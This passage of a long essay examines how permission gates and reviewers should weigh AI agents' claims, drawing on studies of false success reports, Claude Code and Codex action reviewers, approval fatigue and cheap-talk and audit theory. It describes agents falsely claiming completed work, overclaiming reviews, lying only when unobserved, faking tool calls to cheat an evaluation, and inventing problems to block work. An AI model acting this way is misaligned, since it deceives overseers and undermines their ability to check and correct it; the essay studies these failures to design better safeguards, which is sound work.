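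Philipp gives a similar example from the verified checkers. Their specification for one type of certificate requires only that an accepted claim be true. A checker that secretly copies its input to an attacker would meet this specification, and so would one that rejects certain valid certificates when it receives a hidden signal. Proving that a checker meets the specification would therefore not reveal either problem.

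AI can also help write policies. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest agents that draft the formal constraints, explain them in ordinary language and search for outcomes that satisfy the constraints but defeat their purpose. Such an agent might find a flight and a hotel with different dates for the travel contract, or the script that empties the table for the table deletion. This seems well worth doing because people often notice a gap more easily in an example than in a formula.

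A person still has to judge whether the examples cover what matters, and Philipp's experience suggests that the agents' own tests aren't enough. One specification, defining the meaning of an intermediate language in Verus, failed four of its six reviews by separate agents before Philipp accepted it, although the software that relied on it had reported full success every time. No proof can settle whether a specification is what the people involved wanted, even if one could settle whether an implementation meets it.

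### Choosing between the methods

The table deletion would probably need more than one method. The harness can check the backup and the approval, attestation can support the backup service's report, and a proof can cover a script too complicated for a fixed rule to check. The overheads below come from different systems and tasks, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Method | What it establishes | What the gate must trust | What it costs |
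|---|---|---|---|
| Harness check | A fact was true when the harness looked | The harness and every system it queries | Often milliseconds; for tests, a full test run |
| Remote attestation | A machine loaded certain software and signed this output | The chip maker, the verifier and the source of the known good values | Special hardware; about 0.2 seconds per request in the Omega system, after a first request of almost 26 seconds |
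| Re-execution | The same inputs gave the same result elsewhere | That the machines don't share a flaw, and that the inputs were right | The full cost of the work for each repeat |
| Logical proof | Every run of a program, or every modelled outcome of an action, meets the policy | The checker, the policy, the models and the input facts | A search that may be slow or fail; checking took 0.8 to 3.6 milliseconds for the programs of Necula and Lee |
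| Succinct proof | One run of a known program gave this output | The cryptography, the translation into polynomials and the inputs | Far more computing than the run itself; quick to check |

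## What reviewers should see of the agent's own account

Some questions at a gate still require judgement after the harness has collected all the evidence it can, such as whether Maria's "old tables" include `customers_old`. A reviewer, either a person or a model, must then judge the proposed action. The agent can usually explain why it wants to act, and its explanation may give the reviewer useful context, but it may also persuade the reviewer to make the wrong decision.

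### How model judges handle confident claims

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies false success, where an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the environment shows that it hasn't.

The larger of two collections contains 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, a customer service simulation. The final state was wrong in 1,730 runs. The agent claimed success in 35.6% of these failures, admitted failure or handed the customer to a person in 43.5%, and was unclear in the rest. The share of failures with a false claim of success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action must have worked instead of checking.

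False claims made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state. A second party with its own access to the state may well discourage false claims. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only the telecom tasks had such a party, and they also differed from the others in other ways.

The other collection comes from AppWorld, where agents operate personal apps such as email and shopping. It contains 1,879 failed runs by four older model families. In each run the agent had recorded either "success" or "fail" in a database, and in 75.8% of them it recorded "success". Recording that status is close to filling in a true-or-false field at a gate. Because the figure covers only failed runs, it isn't the share of "success" entries that were false.

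Advani then asked five models to judge about 200 of the customer-service runs, split roughly evenly between false and real successes. The score is the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real success, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge scored above 0.65 under any set of instructions, even with the full task specification. The table compares three versions of what the judges saw.

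| Judge | Whole run | Closing message removed | All of the agent's prose removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 |

Advani's explanation is that the judges took confident wording as evidence of success. The judges compared pairs of failed runs, where the agent had claimed success in one and admitted failure in the other. In roughly 70% to 82% of pairs, they rated the run with the admitted failure as more likely to have failed.

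The wording can't be the whole problem, however. Removing the closing message raised the average score only from 0.53 to 0.56, and removing all of the agent's prose raised it to about 0.55. With 200 runs, differences this small could be chance. The judges could still see the tool results but mostly failed to work out from them whether the task was done. All five judges are older models, and current ones may do better.

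Simple detectors did better than the judges. They learn which words and word pairs are typical of false successes, without understanding the task. On tasks outside the training data, the best one scored 0.85 from the closing message alone. It took about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a model judge. So an agent's prose can contain signs that its claim is false, even though the judges read the same prose as reassuring.

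Advani also reports that, when flagging 10% of runs, a detector caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge. The published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's runs but about 45% of the judge's, so flagging 10% of the judge's runs could catch at most about 22% of them. The AppWorld comparison (0.95 for a detector and at most 0.54 for a judge) has a different flaw. Every run in that test had failed, and the score measured whether the judge rated false successes as likelier failures than admitted ones, so a perfect judge would rate them all as certain failures and score 0.5.

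The detectors therefore look useful for choosing which runs a person should check, as Advani recommends, but not for running a gate. Half of the flags in the 10% setting were false alarms. A detector trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored at most about 0.70, and it needed 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain to reach 0.83.

### What Claude Code's reviewer sees

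Anthropic decided to keep all of the agent's prose from the reviewer. In the auto mode of Claude Code, its coding agent, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in the user's place. Shell commands and most other actions need its approval, but reading files and editing files inside the project don't. In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes everything the agent wrote to explain itself, as well as the results its tools returned.

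The classifier does not receive the agent's prose, because an agent can write a persuasive justification for a bad action. It does not receive tool results either, because planted instructions usually arrive through them. Anthropic argues that the classifier seldom needs these results. For example, sending passwords to an outside address conflicts with the user's request regardless of what the agent has just read.

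Anthropic tested two alternatives. When the classifier also saw the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a set of overeager actions. Anthropic gives no figures and added both kinds of text at once, so the test doesn't show how much of the decline came from the agent's explanations. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

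The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no without reasoning, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter blocked.

| | Blocked, of 10,000 real actions (benign) | Missed, of 52 real overeager actions | Missed, of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes nearly all of the false alarms, but it also releases some dangerous actions. Its miss rate of 17% is about nine actions out of 52, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests that led to 253 actions that changed something, and measured a miss rate of 81.0%. Much of that rate came from file edits that never went to the classifier, so it reflects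 the gate's coverage as well as the classifier's judgement.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but accepted something that looked like the user's consent without checking whether it covered the action. One user had written "clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed set of code changes), and the agent took this as permission to overwrite the history of the shared code. Hiding the agent's prose can't prevent this kind of error, because the ambiguity is in the user's own words.

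Later versions have stricter rules about consent. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, an approval in conversation has to name the action and what specifically makes it dangerous, so "you can delete tables" would leave a block in place, while "delete `customers_old`" could lift it. If Maria tells the agent to wait until the migration is done, the wait doesn't end just because the agent judges that it is done. But the classifier rereads the conversation at every check, so it can lose an instruction when the harness shortens a long session, as OpenClaw seems to have lost Yue's.

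Anthropic acknowledges that removing the tool results also removes evidence the classifier could use. Suppose the agent asks to delete table 7714, and Maria has never mentioned that number. The classifier can't tell whether the agent got the number from a database query or made it up. Anthropic accepts this in return for better resistance to planted instructions.

### How carefully people read requests

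People who see many permission prompts tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts in Anthropic's March figures and 97% in its August figures. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, which suggests that they do read and object when a request is worth reading.

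Even someone who reads a prompt may find it hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions went ahead under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that a tool shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may be tired of answering.

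Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode's classifier with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research firm for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it in 143 sessions (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, whereas auto mode's rate stayed the same.

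Anthropic sells the product and ran the study. The testers used an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose and probably knew less than they would in real work about what a command would destroy. They knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful, but not that the study was about permission prompts. The gap is too large to dismiss, but 13.6% is a poor estimate for an engineer guarding her own production database. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study didn't test the harder question of consent, on which the classifier had made most of its mistakes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

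A study with no vendor behind it found people much more attentive than Anthropic's testers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help plan a travel budget. Participants who reviewed each action separately blocked 59.6% of the overreach. They had only 18 prompts to answer, each in plain language, which may explain much of the difference.

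In another version of Yan's study, a model that couldn't see the assistant's dialogue decided which actions to refer to a person. It referred all seven cases of overreach, along with three actions that the task required. People then approved 46.1% of the overreach. Some may have wanted the extra help, since the actions included a $12 insurance policy. But the result also shows that a good automatic reviewer adds little protection if it refers every difficult case to someone who approves it.

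### Giving the reviewer facts

Without the agent's account, the reviewer may have too little information. Anthropic has since made the harness supply some of what is missing. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to code, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and shows the classifier whether there are any such changes. It also checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted.

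Anthropic made these additions after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. Across the attacks Apollo shared and a further set it kept secret, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic changed the classifier's rules at the same time, so the extra facts may not account for all the improvement.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets the reviewer see what a command actually does. Its example is `make clean`, which deletes temporary build files in one project but could delete the source code in another, depending on a file it reads. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox and records the files it changes, the connections it attempts and the secrets it reads. A model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's task. If the model refuses the command, Caper restores the sandbox to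 its earlier state.

On 682 tasks, Caper let harm through in 6.7%, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six other systems. Another test paired each of 102 dangerous tasks with a harmless one that had the same request and command. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks and let harm through in 7.8% of the dangerous ones, compared with at least 35.3% for the other systems. Auto mode was among the six, but Wu and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier instead of its usual model. Caper can only reverse changes inside its sandbox, so a deletion on a live database server would still need a rehearsal on a restored copy.

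OpenAI gives the reviewer more of the agent's account. In Codex, its coding agent, a separate reviewing agent decides on requests to act outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer sees the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, but rarely does. Because it sees the tool results, it can often tell where a table number came from, which Anthropic's classifier can't.

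In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that, at OpenAI, the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and approved 99.1% of real requests. We can't tell whether this design is better than Anthropic's by comparing its 9.7% miss rate with Anthropic's 17%, because OpenAI used invented cases and Anthropic used real ones. Trębacz and colleagues also found cases in which the reviewer could be misled into approving a command.

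### Judging first and reading the explanation afterwards

The best argument for showing reviewers an agent's explanation is that it can reveal a problem that the action doesn't. If the PocketOS agent had disclosed its guess before the deletion, for example, a reviewer would have had a strong reason to refuse a request that otherwise looked ordinary. Both companies accept a version of this argument. Anthropic describes its classifier and the monitoring of an agent's reasoning as complementary, and Trębacz and colleagues say their reviewer needs such monitoring alongside it, because a model that hides its intent can submit a request that looks harmless. And if the gate checks whether the agent considered less destructive options, the agent's explanation is nearly the only evidence.

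The argument for hiding explanations is that reviewers trust them too much. Advani's judges did, and in Ray's experiment a short note about prior approval made most judges miss more attacks. Even accurate labels can mislead. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* that proving subagents' identities genuine increased the harm, and that hiding those identities from the agent in charge helped more consistently.

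A gate can get some of the benefit of explanations with less of the risk if the reviewer sees them only after making a first judgement. Advani used this order to check the labels in the study: annotators classified each run themselves before they saw the automatic label, so it couldn't influence their first answer. For the table deletion, it could work as follows:

1. The reviewer receives Maria's messages, the exact request and the facts that the harness has collected, and records a verdict with a reason.
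2. The harness then reveals the agent's explanation.
3. If the explanation reveals a problem, such as a guess about which database this is, the reviewer can change an approval to a refusal.
4. If the explanation contains a reason to approve, such as "Maria named this table on Tuesday", the harness looks for that message. The reviewer can change a refusal to an approval only if the harness finds it.
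5. The harness stores both verdicts, so the operator can later count how often explanations changed a decision and whether the changes were right.

The reviewer has to read the agent's explanations for approved actions as well as blocked ones. Anthropic's slower stage reconsiders only actions that the fast filter has blocked, so it can release actions but can't stop one that the filter missed. An explanation shown only at such a stage could only help the agent get actions approved. An alternative is to give the explanation to a separate monitor, instead of the main reviewer, that can block actions but can't approve them.

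Codex has a related procedure that lets the user approve a single retry of one exact action the reviewer has refused. The reviewer sees this approval when it judges the action again, and it can still refuse if its policy doesn't allow the user to override that kind of refusal. The new information comes from the user, so the agent can't get a refusal reconsidered just by making a better argument.

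None of these studies compared reviewers who read the explanation first with reviewers who read it afterwards, so the benefit of this order at a gate is a reasonable guess. It would also add work for people who already see too many prompts. A reviewer could go through both steps for a permanent deletion, but probably not for every command in a long session.

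## How much weight an unverifiable claim should carry

Reviewers, and designers who write fixed rules for the gate, have to decide how far to believe the parts of an agent's explanation that nobody can check. The weight of a claim depends on how much more likely the agent is to make it when it is true than when it is false. An agent that enters "true" in every form gives the gate no information, even if most of its entries are correct.

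Probability theory gives an exact formula. If the odds are the number of true cases for each false one, then

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{claim})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{claim})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{false})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A signal with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) calls it neutral.

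In OverclaimBench, which tests agents on file reviews, agents reviewed every file in 366 runs and skipped files in 774. They claimed a complete review in 409 (52.8%) of the runs where they skipped files. Even if they also claimed one in all 366 complete runs, a claim would raise the odds of a complete review by a factor of only about 1.9 (1/0.528). The odds would then be 366 to 409, so the claim would still be more likely to be false than true.

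The ceiling is about 1.4 for Claude Fable 5 and about 10 for Grok-4.6, which rarely made a false claim because it usually didn't mention its gaps. The claims also gave little indication of how much work was missing. Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

### A backup that may not work

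Deleting the table requires a backup that can be restored. Suppose that 95% of the deletion requests reaching the gate concern a database with a good backup, or odds of 19 to 1. Suppose also that the agent reports "backup verified" in 98% of the good cases and 80% of the bad ones, and that a restore test by the harness passes 97% of good backups and 1% of bad ones. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a restore test can distinguish good backups from bad ones much better than the agent's report does.

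| What the gate learns | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the backup is good |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 19 to 1 |
| The agent reports "backup verified" | 0.98/0.80 = 1.225 | 23 to 1 |
| The agent doesn't report it | 0.02/0.20 = 0.1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| The restore test passes | 0.97/0.01 = 97 | 1,843 to 1 |
| The restore test fails | 0.03/0.99 ≈ 0.03 | 0.6 to 1 |

How high the odds must be depends on what is at stake. Let $p$ be the probability that the backup is good, $B$ the benefit of a correct deletion and $L$ the loss from a wrong one. Opening the gate is worthwhile if $pB > (1-p)L$, which means

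$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{L}{B}$$

If the loss from a wrong deletion is 1,000 times the benefit of a correct one, the odds that the deletion is correct must exceed 1,000 to 1, and only the restore test raises them that high. With these figures, the agent's claim would change the decision only if the loss were between 19 and 23 times the benefit. Below that range the gate could open without the claim, and above it the claim would not be enough to open the gate.

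The test's own error rate matters just as much. If it passed 2% of bad backups instead of 1%, the odds would be about 922 to 1 and the gate would have to stay closed. That rate must include every way the test can mislead, such as testing the wrong backup. The 95% also has to come from a source other than the agent, and it should describe the databases that agents actually ask to change. An agent that tidies up abandoned projects will probably find missing backups more often than the company average.

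### When the agent wants the gate to open

The table treats the agent's error rates as fixed, but they depend on the gate's rule if the agent wants the gate to open and knows that "true" opens it. Economists model this situation as cheap talk, in which an informed sender makes a free, uncheckable statement to a receiver, who then acts.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that a sender who wants something different from the receiver can credibly report only a range, and that the ranges can be finer when their preferences are closer. Suppose a job's safety score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a reviewer wants to give the agent an amount of freedom equal to the score. The agent always wants 0.12 more. If the reviewer took exact scores at face value, the agent would add 0.12 to each. The agent can therefore credibly convey only whether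 the score is below or above 0.26, and the reviewer grants 0.13 or 0.63, the midpoints of the two ranges. An agent whose score is exactly 0.26 would like 0.38, equally far from both, so it gains nothing by giving the wrong range. With a bias of 0.01 there can be seven ranges, and with a bias of 0.25 or more there is only one, so the agent can convey nothing about the score.

A gate that only allows or refuses is a harder case, because an agent that wants to finish its task wants "allow" whatever the facts are. Wolitzky's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024) give this as an example in which no equilibrium is informative. The agent enters "true" whether or not the precondition holds, so its claim has a likelihood ratio of 1.

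There is an exception when the agent has no stake in the answer. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products who wants to sell one of them and doesn't care which. The seller can credibly say which is better, which raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 in the example. Similarly, an agent that must delete one of two tables to free disk space, and doesn't care which, has no reason to lie about which one fewer programs use. Its answer would help in choosing between the tables but wouldn't establish that either is safe to delete. Wolitzky also doubts how robust such results are, since a slight preference for one option could determine what the speaker says.

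The theory assumes that the sender knows the facts, has a stable aim, can predict the receiver's response and loses nothing by lying. A trained model only partly fits these assumptions. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put eight language models in the sender's role and collected nearly 40,000 messages. The models typically reported the true number plus their bias instead of the vague ranges the theory predicts, and telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. When the researchers told them how many ranges the theory predicts, the four reasoning models could often state the right ones (Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84% to 99% of its messages), but no model used them unprompted.

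This is weak evidence of honesty. The simulated receiver had learned how each model's messages related to the truth, so it could correct for exaggeration, and vagueness only hurt the sender. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show what the models would do when vagueness benefits the sender. Such a correction also can't work on a true-or-false field, because an agent that exaggerates enters "true" for both good and bad backups, so the receiver can't distinguish them from the entry alone.

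A model can behave like the sender in the theory without reasoning strategically. If "true" opens the gate and training rewards finishing the task, training will tend to favour "true" regardless of the facts. Honesty training works against this by penalising false statements. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to information that nobody can falsify, and a model with some honesty training probably belongs in between.

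What the training penalises also matters. *Truth and Deception* (2026) compares a penalty for lying with one for deceiving. A penalty only for false statements would not have applied to GPT-5.6-terra's true but misleading report that it had "enumerated and compiled" every module.

### Checkable facts and silence

The prediction reverses if the sender can withhold facts but can't misstate them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". A seller who says nothing must have an empty box. Since buyers assume the worst, the seller does best to state the exact number.

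Milgrom proved a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data. He also showed that when the buyer can take in only a limited number of them, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a request form has room for three test results and the agent has twenty. A reviewer should expect to see the best three and assume that the other seventeen are no better than the worst one shown.

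These results need three assumptions, including that false statements are impossible and that disclosure requires no effort or sacrifice. At a gate, the first holds only for facts that the harness looks up, such as a backup identifier, and not for a sentence about the backup. The second is nearly true for an agent that already has the identifier.

The third assumption, that the receiver knows the sender is informed, often fails because an agent may never have looked for a backup. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) cites a 1985 result by Dye that the receiver then can't tell whether a silent sender is concealing something or doesn't know. This is less of a problem for a gate than for a buyer, because neither concealment nor ignorance justifies deleting a table. The difference matters only for the next step, since an agent that hasn't looked for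 a backup can still do so.

The same study applies the theory to the age of information. If certifying an observation takes resources, senders certify fresh observations and leave sufficiently stale ones uncertified. A gate should therefore treat an undated backup record as old.

A trained model may leave out information carelessly rather than deliberately. An overseer can still treat silence as bad news as long as the agent is silent more often in bad cases than in good ones.

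### Checking some of the claims

Checks take time and money, so a gate may not be able to check everything. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies a firm whose investors can't see its profit without paying for an audit. If they never audit, the repayment can't depend on the profit, because the firm would always report whichever figure led to the lowest payment. Under certain conditions, the best contract with fixed rules resembles ordinary debt. The firm pays a set amount, and the investors audit only when it reports that it can't.

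A gate that has no checks has to treat an agent's "true" and "false" alike. If it does have checks, it should use them on claims that would open the gate. If the agent reports that there is no backup, the harness can keep the gate closed without confirming this.

Townsend assumes that both sides commit to the plan in advance and that an audit always reveals the truth. Software can easily commit to a rule, but no restore test is perfect. The theory also assumes that the firm maximises its own payoff, which describes some trained models better than others.

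Townsend further showed that random audits can be better than fixed ones, because the threat of an audit keeps the firm honest at a lower cost. Let $G$ be the agent's gain from a false claim that succeeds, $F$ the penalty for one that the audit detects, and $q$ the probability of detection. A false claim is worth $(1-q)G - qF$ on average. If an honest answer is worth 0, lying doesn't pay when

$$q > \frac{G}{G+F}$$

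If the penalty for a false claim is nine times the gain, the chance of detection must exceed 10% to deter the agent from making one. If an audit catches 80% of the false claims it examines, the harness has to audit more than 12.5% of claims. With no penalty, the chance of detection would have to exceed 100%, which is impossible. So a gate that only refuses the false claims it catches doesn't deter them, because the agent loses nothing by trying.

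It isn't obvious what would count as a penalty for a model. Economists who study audits in settings without monetary payments use other sanctions. In *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022), an agent caught lying by an audit gets none of the good on offer, and in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025), a caught agent can lose its place in later rounds. A harness can similarly withdraw an agent's permissions for the rest of a session. This deters a model only if its behaviour depends on what it can do later, and many sessions end when the task does.

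Developers can penalize false claims more directly in training by lowering the reward for runs in which an audit found one. The inequality then compares the average reward for lying with the average reward for honesty, and it does not depend on whether the model has anything like fear. But the penalty applies only to lies that audits catch, so training could also teach the model to lie where audits are weak.

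Townsend notes that if a penalty can be unlimited, audits can be almost arbitrarily rare. That probably doesn't apply to training, which needs a fair number of caught examples to change a model's behaviour. Severe penalties also make the auditor's mistakes more serious. The restore test in the example fails 3% of good backups, so the harness should repeat a failed test before concluding that the agent lied.

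### How far to trust clean audits

Audits also measure how often an agent's claims are false. If the harness audits 300 claims at random and finds no false ones, the false-claim rate is probably below 1%. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand: after $n$ cases without an event, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to $3/n$. It follows from asking which rate $r$ would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

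$$(1-r)^{300} = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; r \approx 0.01$$

A false-claim rate of 1% means odds of 99 to 1 that a claim is true, but the table deletion requires odds of 1,000 to 1. The operator would need about 3,000 clean audits to lower the upper bound on the false-claim rate to the required level of about 0.1%.

The bound also assumes that an audit catches every false claim it examines. If audits catch only 80% of false claims, 300 clean audits give a bound of 1.25%. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial reports no side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

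A larger problem is that the audited claims have to resemble the ones the gate will rely on. An agent that can recognise an audit can be honest only during audits. Smyth and colleagues note that if models overclaim more when they think nobody is watching, OverclaimBench understates how often they overclaim.

The agent may also lie only in rare situations. Suppose it lies only when a request involves the customer payments database, which happens once in 10,000 requests. There is a 97% chance that 300 random audits will include no such request and so find no lies.

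The harness can reduce these risks by auditing live requests chosen at random after the agent has committed to its claim, and by checking every claim in the rare categories where a mistake would be worst. This doesn't help if the agent lies in a situation that nobody thought to list. An audit after an irreversible action may deter or expose future lies, but it can't undo the action.

An audit is also only as reliable as the records it draws on. Smyth and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on an evaluation. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they tested ways to tamper with the transcripts. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

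### Rules for the gate

A gate should close when an agent admits that a precondition isn't met, but it shouldn't open on the agent's assurance alone. The backup table has this asymmetry, since a missing "verified" divides the odds by ten while "verified" multiplies them by only 1.2. Wolitzky also gives a strategic reason, which is that a sender known to exaggerate can credibly "confess" to the worst case because nobody with that bias would want to fake it.

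If every admission ends the task, agents may learn to stop admitting problems. According to Smyth and colleagues, training may already have had this effect, if graders rated reports that disclosed a gap below reports that claimed to be complete. An admission should therefore lead to a remedy where possible. For example, when the agent reports that there is no backup, the harness can make one and then re-evaluate the request. A more capable deceptive agent will admit less, so the absence of an admission is less reassuring, but an admission still deserves attention. A capable agent could also invent problems to block work it doesn't want done, so a person should look into repeated stops.

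If nothing can verify a condition, the designer can limit the loss instead. The required odds equal the loss divided by the benefit, so a gate that would need 1,000 to 1 for a whole database might need only 15 to 1 for one small table. The limit has to cover the total loss, because an agent that can refund $50 without a check can refund $50,000 in a thousand steps. This matters more for more capable agents, which can work faster and find ways to split a large action into small ones. The harness should apply one limit to all copies of the agent together.

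Another way to lower the loss is to require that actions be reversible. The harness can withdraw access to the table and keep the data for 30 days instead of deleting it. If the loss from undoing a mistake is only five times the benefit, the original odds of 19 to 1 are sufficient, and the gate doesn't need any claim from the agent about the backup. A more capable agent may destroy the retained copy or hide the damage until the 30 days are over, so the copy must be outside the agent's permissions, and something other than the agent should check for problems before the period ends. Requiring reversibility doesn't help with a leaked password, because nobody can make it secret again.

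A claim can also direct a check without being evidence itself. "Backup 8841 passed a restore test at 3:00" gives the harness a record to look up, which may save it from searching thousands. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) supports checking claims selectively. In its optimal procedure for a group decision, the organiser verifies a member's report only if it is decisive. For example, if Maria hasn't approved the deletion, the harness doesn't need to run a resource-intensive restore test yet.

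More capable agents can give the harness better directions, but, like Milgrom's salesman, they can also steer it towards the records that look best. The harness should therefore choose some checks without the agent's help, and more of them as agents improve.

Finally, evidence that the agent produced doesn't count as a second source. Suppose the agent reports "backup verified" and attaches a log excerpt that it copied out itself. It would be a mistake to multiply the odds by 1.225 for the claim and then by 97 for the log. The second factor has to take the first claim into account:

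$$\frac{P(\text{log}\mid\text{good backup, claim})}{P(\text{log}\mid\text{bad backup, claim})}$$

If an agent attaches a matching excerpt to 99% of its true claims and 95% of its false ones, an excerpt raises the odds that a claim is true by a factor of only 1.04, from about 23 to 1 to about 24 to 1. A subagent that repeats the main agent's claim also adds little evidence, and largely the same is true of a second copy of the same model that reads the same misleading file. As agents get better at producing convincing documents, the factor gets closer to 1.

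### What honest agents lose

These rules seem to waste what an honest agent knows. After hours of work on a database, the agent may have noticed things that no log contains, and a gate that assigns its claims a factor of 1.2 will refuse many harmless deletions. People can be too sceptical. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites some experiments in which receivers gave biased messages too much weight, and others in which they discounted information too strongly.

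In the backup example, at odds of 23 to 1, refusing gives up about 0.96 units of benefit on average and avoids about 41 units of loss. An honest agent can usually recover most of what it loses by pointing to evidence the gate can check, just as Grossman's seller can open the box.

An agent's claims could in principle carry more weight if it had a good record. If a model reported "verified" in only 0.1% of cases with a bad backup, the ratio would be 980 and the odds about 18,600 to 1, which would open the gate without a restore test. But to support a figure of 0.1%, the operator would need about 3,000 such cases with no false claim. Bad backups are rare, so the operator would have to plant most of them, and a capable model might recognise the planted ones. A good record also covers only one version of a model on one kind of task, and it may not hold for the next version.

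Greater capability doesn't automatically justify more trust in an agent's word. It should reduce honest mistakes, which raises the likelihood ratio, but it also makes a clean record easier to fake. An honest agent loses something under these rules when no record could support its claim, such as a claim that it seriously considered less destructive options. A gate can reduce that loss by offering a reversible version of the action that doesn't depend on the agent's word.
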